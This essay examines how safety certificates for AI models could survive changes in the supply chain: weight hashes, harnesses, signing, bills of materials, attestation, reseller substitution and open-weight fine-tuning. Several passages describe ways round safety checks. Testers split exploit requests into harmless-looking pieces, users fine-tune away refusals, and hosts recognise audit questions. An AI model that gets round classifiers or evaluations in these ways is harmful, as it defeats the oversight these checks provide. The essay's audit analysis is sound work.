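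A hash of a model's weights does not identify the safeguards deployed with them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use, and its classifiers block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. With the safeguards off, the model built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. If a certifier tested Fable but recorded only the hash of its weights, Mythos would also match the certificate.

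On most interfaces, when Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Fable's certificate would therefore have to list two sets of weights and the rule for switching between them.

The system prompt also affects test results. Anthropic sent its models harmful requests, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and measured how often they responded harmlessly. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 did so 94.67 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 96.34 per cent of the time. On the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the rates were 99.53 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 98.54 per cent for Opus 5. An auditor could therefore find either model safer, depending on the system prompt.

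A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to a test. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

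| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so comparing them slightly understates the effect of the harness. At high effort, the harness alone raises the score from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent. OpenAI reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

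These scores measure skill at games, but the same thing could happen in a safety test. An auditor using a basic harness might conclude that a model can't carry out a long attack on a water system, even though the same model could do it with a customer's better harness. The auditor should test the model in the strongest set-up that customers can get, and record that set-up on the certificate.

Even a fault in the software that runs a model can change its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Checking the hash of the weights wouldn't have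 revealed any of these bugs.

### What the available tools prove

To sign a model, the developer lists the hash of every file and adds a digital signature to the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for this, which NVIDIA uses for the models in its NGC catalogue. A signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe.

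An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its training data and the older model it builds on, along with its licence and known limitations. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. Every bill had the basic technical fields, but only 39 per cent named a dataset. Because the researchers made the bills themselves, the study shows how little developers disclose, but not how many use bills of materials.

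Developers usually write these descriptions by hand, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that nobody can guarantee they are complete or accurate. Its system produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. This is a form of build provenance, a record of how a developer built a model. It is harder to falsify afterwards than a description written by hand, but an auditor still has to trust the system that recorded it.

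Hardware attestation is a way to check what is running now. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that some processors have a protected area that even the computer's operating system can't read. The processor hashes the code and data loaded there and signs a report of the result, which a customer can compare with a list of approved hashes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside this protected area, so that users can verify the result while the developer keeps its weights secret.

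Customers then have to trust the hardware maker. Researchers have also published practical attacks on such hardware, including one called BadRAM. These attacks are a problem because a cloud provider owns the machines that are supposed to prevent it from cheating.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, covers a model's outputs. A program that makes an image can attach a signed record of where the image came from and how it was edited. This can help a newspaper check a picture, but a screenshot doesn't include the record, so a missing record proves nothing. The standard would hardly help the town, since criminals who got attack instructions from a model would have no reason to keep the record.

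Sharif has drafted a specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force that would cover training data, weights, deployment and outputs together. It is an individual's proposal and has no official standing.

### The developer hands over its model

Suppose a developer's model gets a certificate because an outside team found that it gives no substantial help to someone attacking a water system. A cloud provider sells access to the model, and a maintenance company adapts it for engineers who look after pumps.

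The developer gives the cloud provider the signed files, the certificate number, and a list of the safeguards, prompt, tools and settings that the auditor tested. The provider calculates the hashes itself, compares them with the signed list and looks up the certificate in a public register.

Matching hashes show that the files arrived intact, but not that the auditor received the same files. The auditor should therefore calculate the hashes too and print them on the certificate. Otherwise, a developer could send a cautious model to the auditor and a different one to its customers.

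A certificate's claim about a model no longer holds if the developer then ships new weights or a weaker classifier. The developer would have to pay for a new test before using the certificate again, and an independent auditor should run the test.

### The cloud provider serves it

A cloud provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with less precision) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "substitution" for replacing the model on every request and "dilution" for replacing it on only some.

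Both problems seem to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses where customers send their requests) at three resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. *KBF* (2026) found a lower rate, with 7 of 28 endpoints inconsistent with the advertised model. Neither result is good evidence about the large cloud providers. *Real Money, Fake Models* deliberately excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

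A provider with suitable hardware can pass on an attestation report that identifies the weights, classifiers and program it has loaded. Without this report, customers see only the answers, which differ even among honest providers because they choose different settings and add their own system prompts.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It first adjusts for differences that affect all of a provider's answers, then counts the individual answers that still look odd for the claimed model. The company tested it in 16 settings with 200 requests each, replacing a tenth of the answers with another model's. In 13 settings, it detected the replacement at least 69 per cent of the time. In one, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, it detected nothing. Its highest false-alarm rate for an honest endpoint was 6.9 per cent, so a scheme that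 checked 100 honest endpoints might wrongly accuse up to seven.

Auditors also need their own copy of the weights to use this method, so they can't use it on a secret model without the developer's help. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check that is possible if the provider cooperates. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so the auditor's trusted copy should produce nearly the same words. The check detected heavy quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or parts of words).

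These checks test whether a provider is running the right model and running it correctly. A provider that switched off the classifiers would still be running the right weights, and its answers to ordinary questions would look normal. A safety scheme would also have to send requests that the classifiers ought to block.

A provider that quantizes the model should get an auditor to repeat the safety tests on the smaller version, unless the developer has already had that version certified. A provider that secretly mixes in another model has made a false claim.

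### A company changes it and adds tools

The maintenance company fine-tunes the model by training it further on pump manuals. This changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches and the certificate no longer applies. The company can still truthfully say that its product is based on a certified model, and a signed record of the old hash, the training data and the new hash would support that claim. But it can't say that its own model passed the water test, because the manuals may have given the model exactly the knowledge the auditor had found it lacked.

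If the company only adds a tool that sends commands to pumps, the hash still matches. This change is easier to overlook than fine-tuning but could be more dangerous, because a model that could only describe how to open a valve can now open one.

The company might also combine the certified model with another one. Anthropic's outside testers tried this with Fable 5.1, splitting attacks into requests that looked harmless. In four sessions they got a working exploit with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone, so this is limited evidence of extra danger, but it shows why someone has to test the combination.

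If a pump stops, the water utility will want to know whether the model gave the command. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four vendors it compared offered a form of signing that can help link a model's reasoning to its use of tools. But only the vendor can check these signatures, so the utility would have to take the vendor's word.

### Who tests again?

Whoever makes a change should arrange the new test, since the developer may not even know about it.

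| Change | Do the weights still match? | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on another server | Yes | Nothing, if hashes and settings match |
| Quantization | No | The original safety tests |
| New system prompt | Yes | Responses to harmful requests |
| Weaker classifier | Yes | All tests of misuse |
| New tool | Yes | The whole system, including the tool |
| Fine-tuning | No | Everything |

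A maintenance company with 20 employees can't pay for an audit every time it edits a prompt. The developer could instead have a range of changes tested in advance. The certificate might allow any system prompt that keeps a fixed set of safety instructions and any tool that only reads documents. A company that stayed within these limits would sign a declaration and keep records for a certifier to check at random. An auditor can't test every combination in advance, so fine-tuning and tools that control machinery should still need their own tests.

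### Models that anyone can download

Users can check the hash of an open-weight model themselves, because the developer has published the weights. But the developer can't make them keep the classifiers or the system prompt, and users can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The auditor should therefore test the weights without any safeguards, and again after a serious attempt to train the refusals away. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the scheme owner can withdraw the certificate, but no one can recall the copies users have already downloaded.

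People who run these models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate a file exactly from the original weights, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment.

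The third party could sign its version, but so could someone who had hidden a malicious change in it. An exact reconstruction is better evidence because it shows that the file comes from the original. When Liu and Tsai supplied missing settings for four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Publishing a few more details could therefore solve much of the problem, although it wouldn't help if the original weights were dangerous.

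Companies that host open-weight models for others also get different results from the same model. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in 2025 that customers couldn't reliably predict a hosted model's performance even if they knew how the host had quantized it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has released a public tool for checking how well other companies run its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents the tool and, for comparison, Moonshot's own results on tasks such as mathematics and reading text in images. A scheme owner could publish safety tests in the same way, but a dishonest host might recognise the questions and treat them differently, so some would have to stay secret.

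### What AI can take from forestry

FSC's public database would need few changes to cover AI models. Anyone could enter a model's hash, a certificate number or a cloud provider's name and see whether the certificate was valid, which set-up the auditor had tested and which changes the certificate allowed. Users of an online service can't calculate the model's hash, so the register would also have to list the providers licensed to pass on the claim.

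Handover records would work for AI models too. Each company that passed on the claim would need its own certificate, as a sawmill does, but its certifier would check versions and settings instead of volumes. ASI's method of comparing what buyers and sellers report could also apply. If the developer's records show that it delivered version 4 in March and withdrew version 3, but the cloud provider reports that it still serves version 3, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

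FSC's methods for mixed products would not work for AI models. Certified forests benefit even when a mill mixes their wood with uncertified wood. But if a cloud provider sent 90 per cent of requests to a certified model and the rest, at random, to an uncertified one, a criminal who sent 20 requests would have an 88 per cent chance of reaching the uncertified model at least once.
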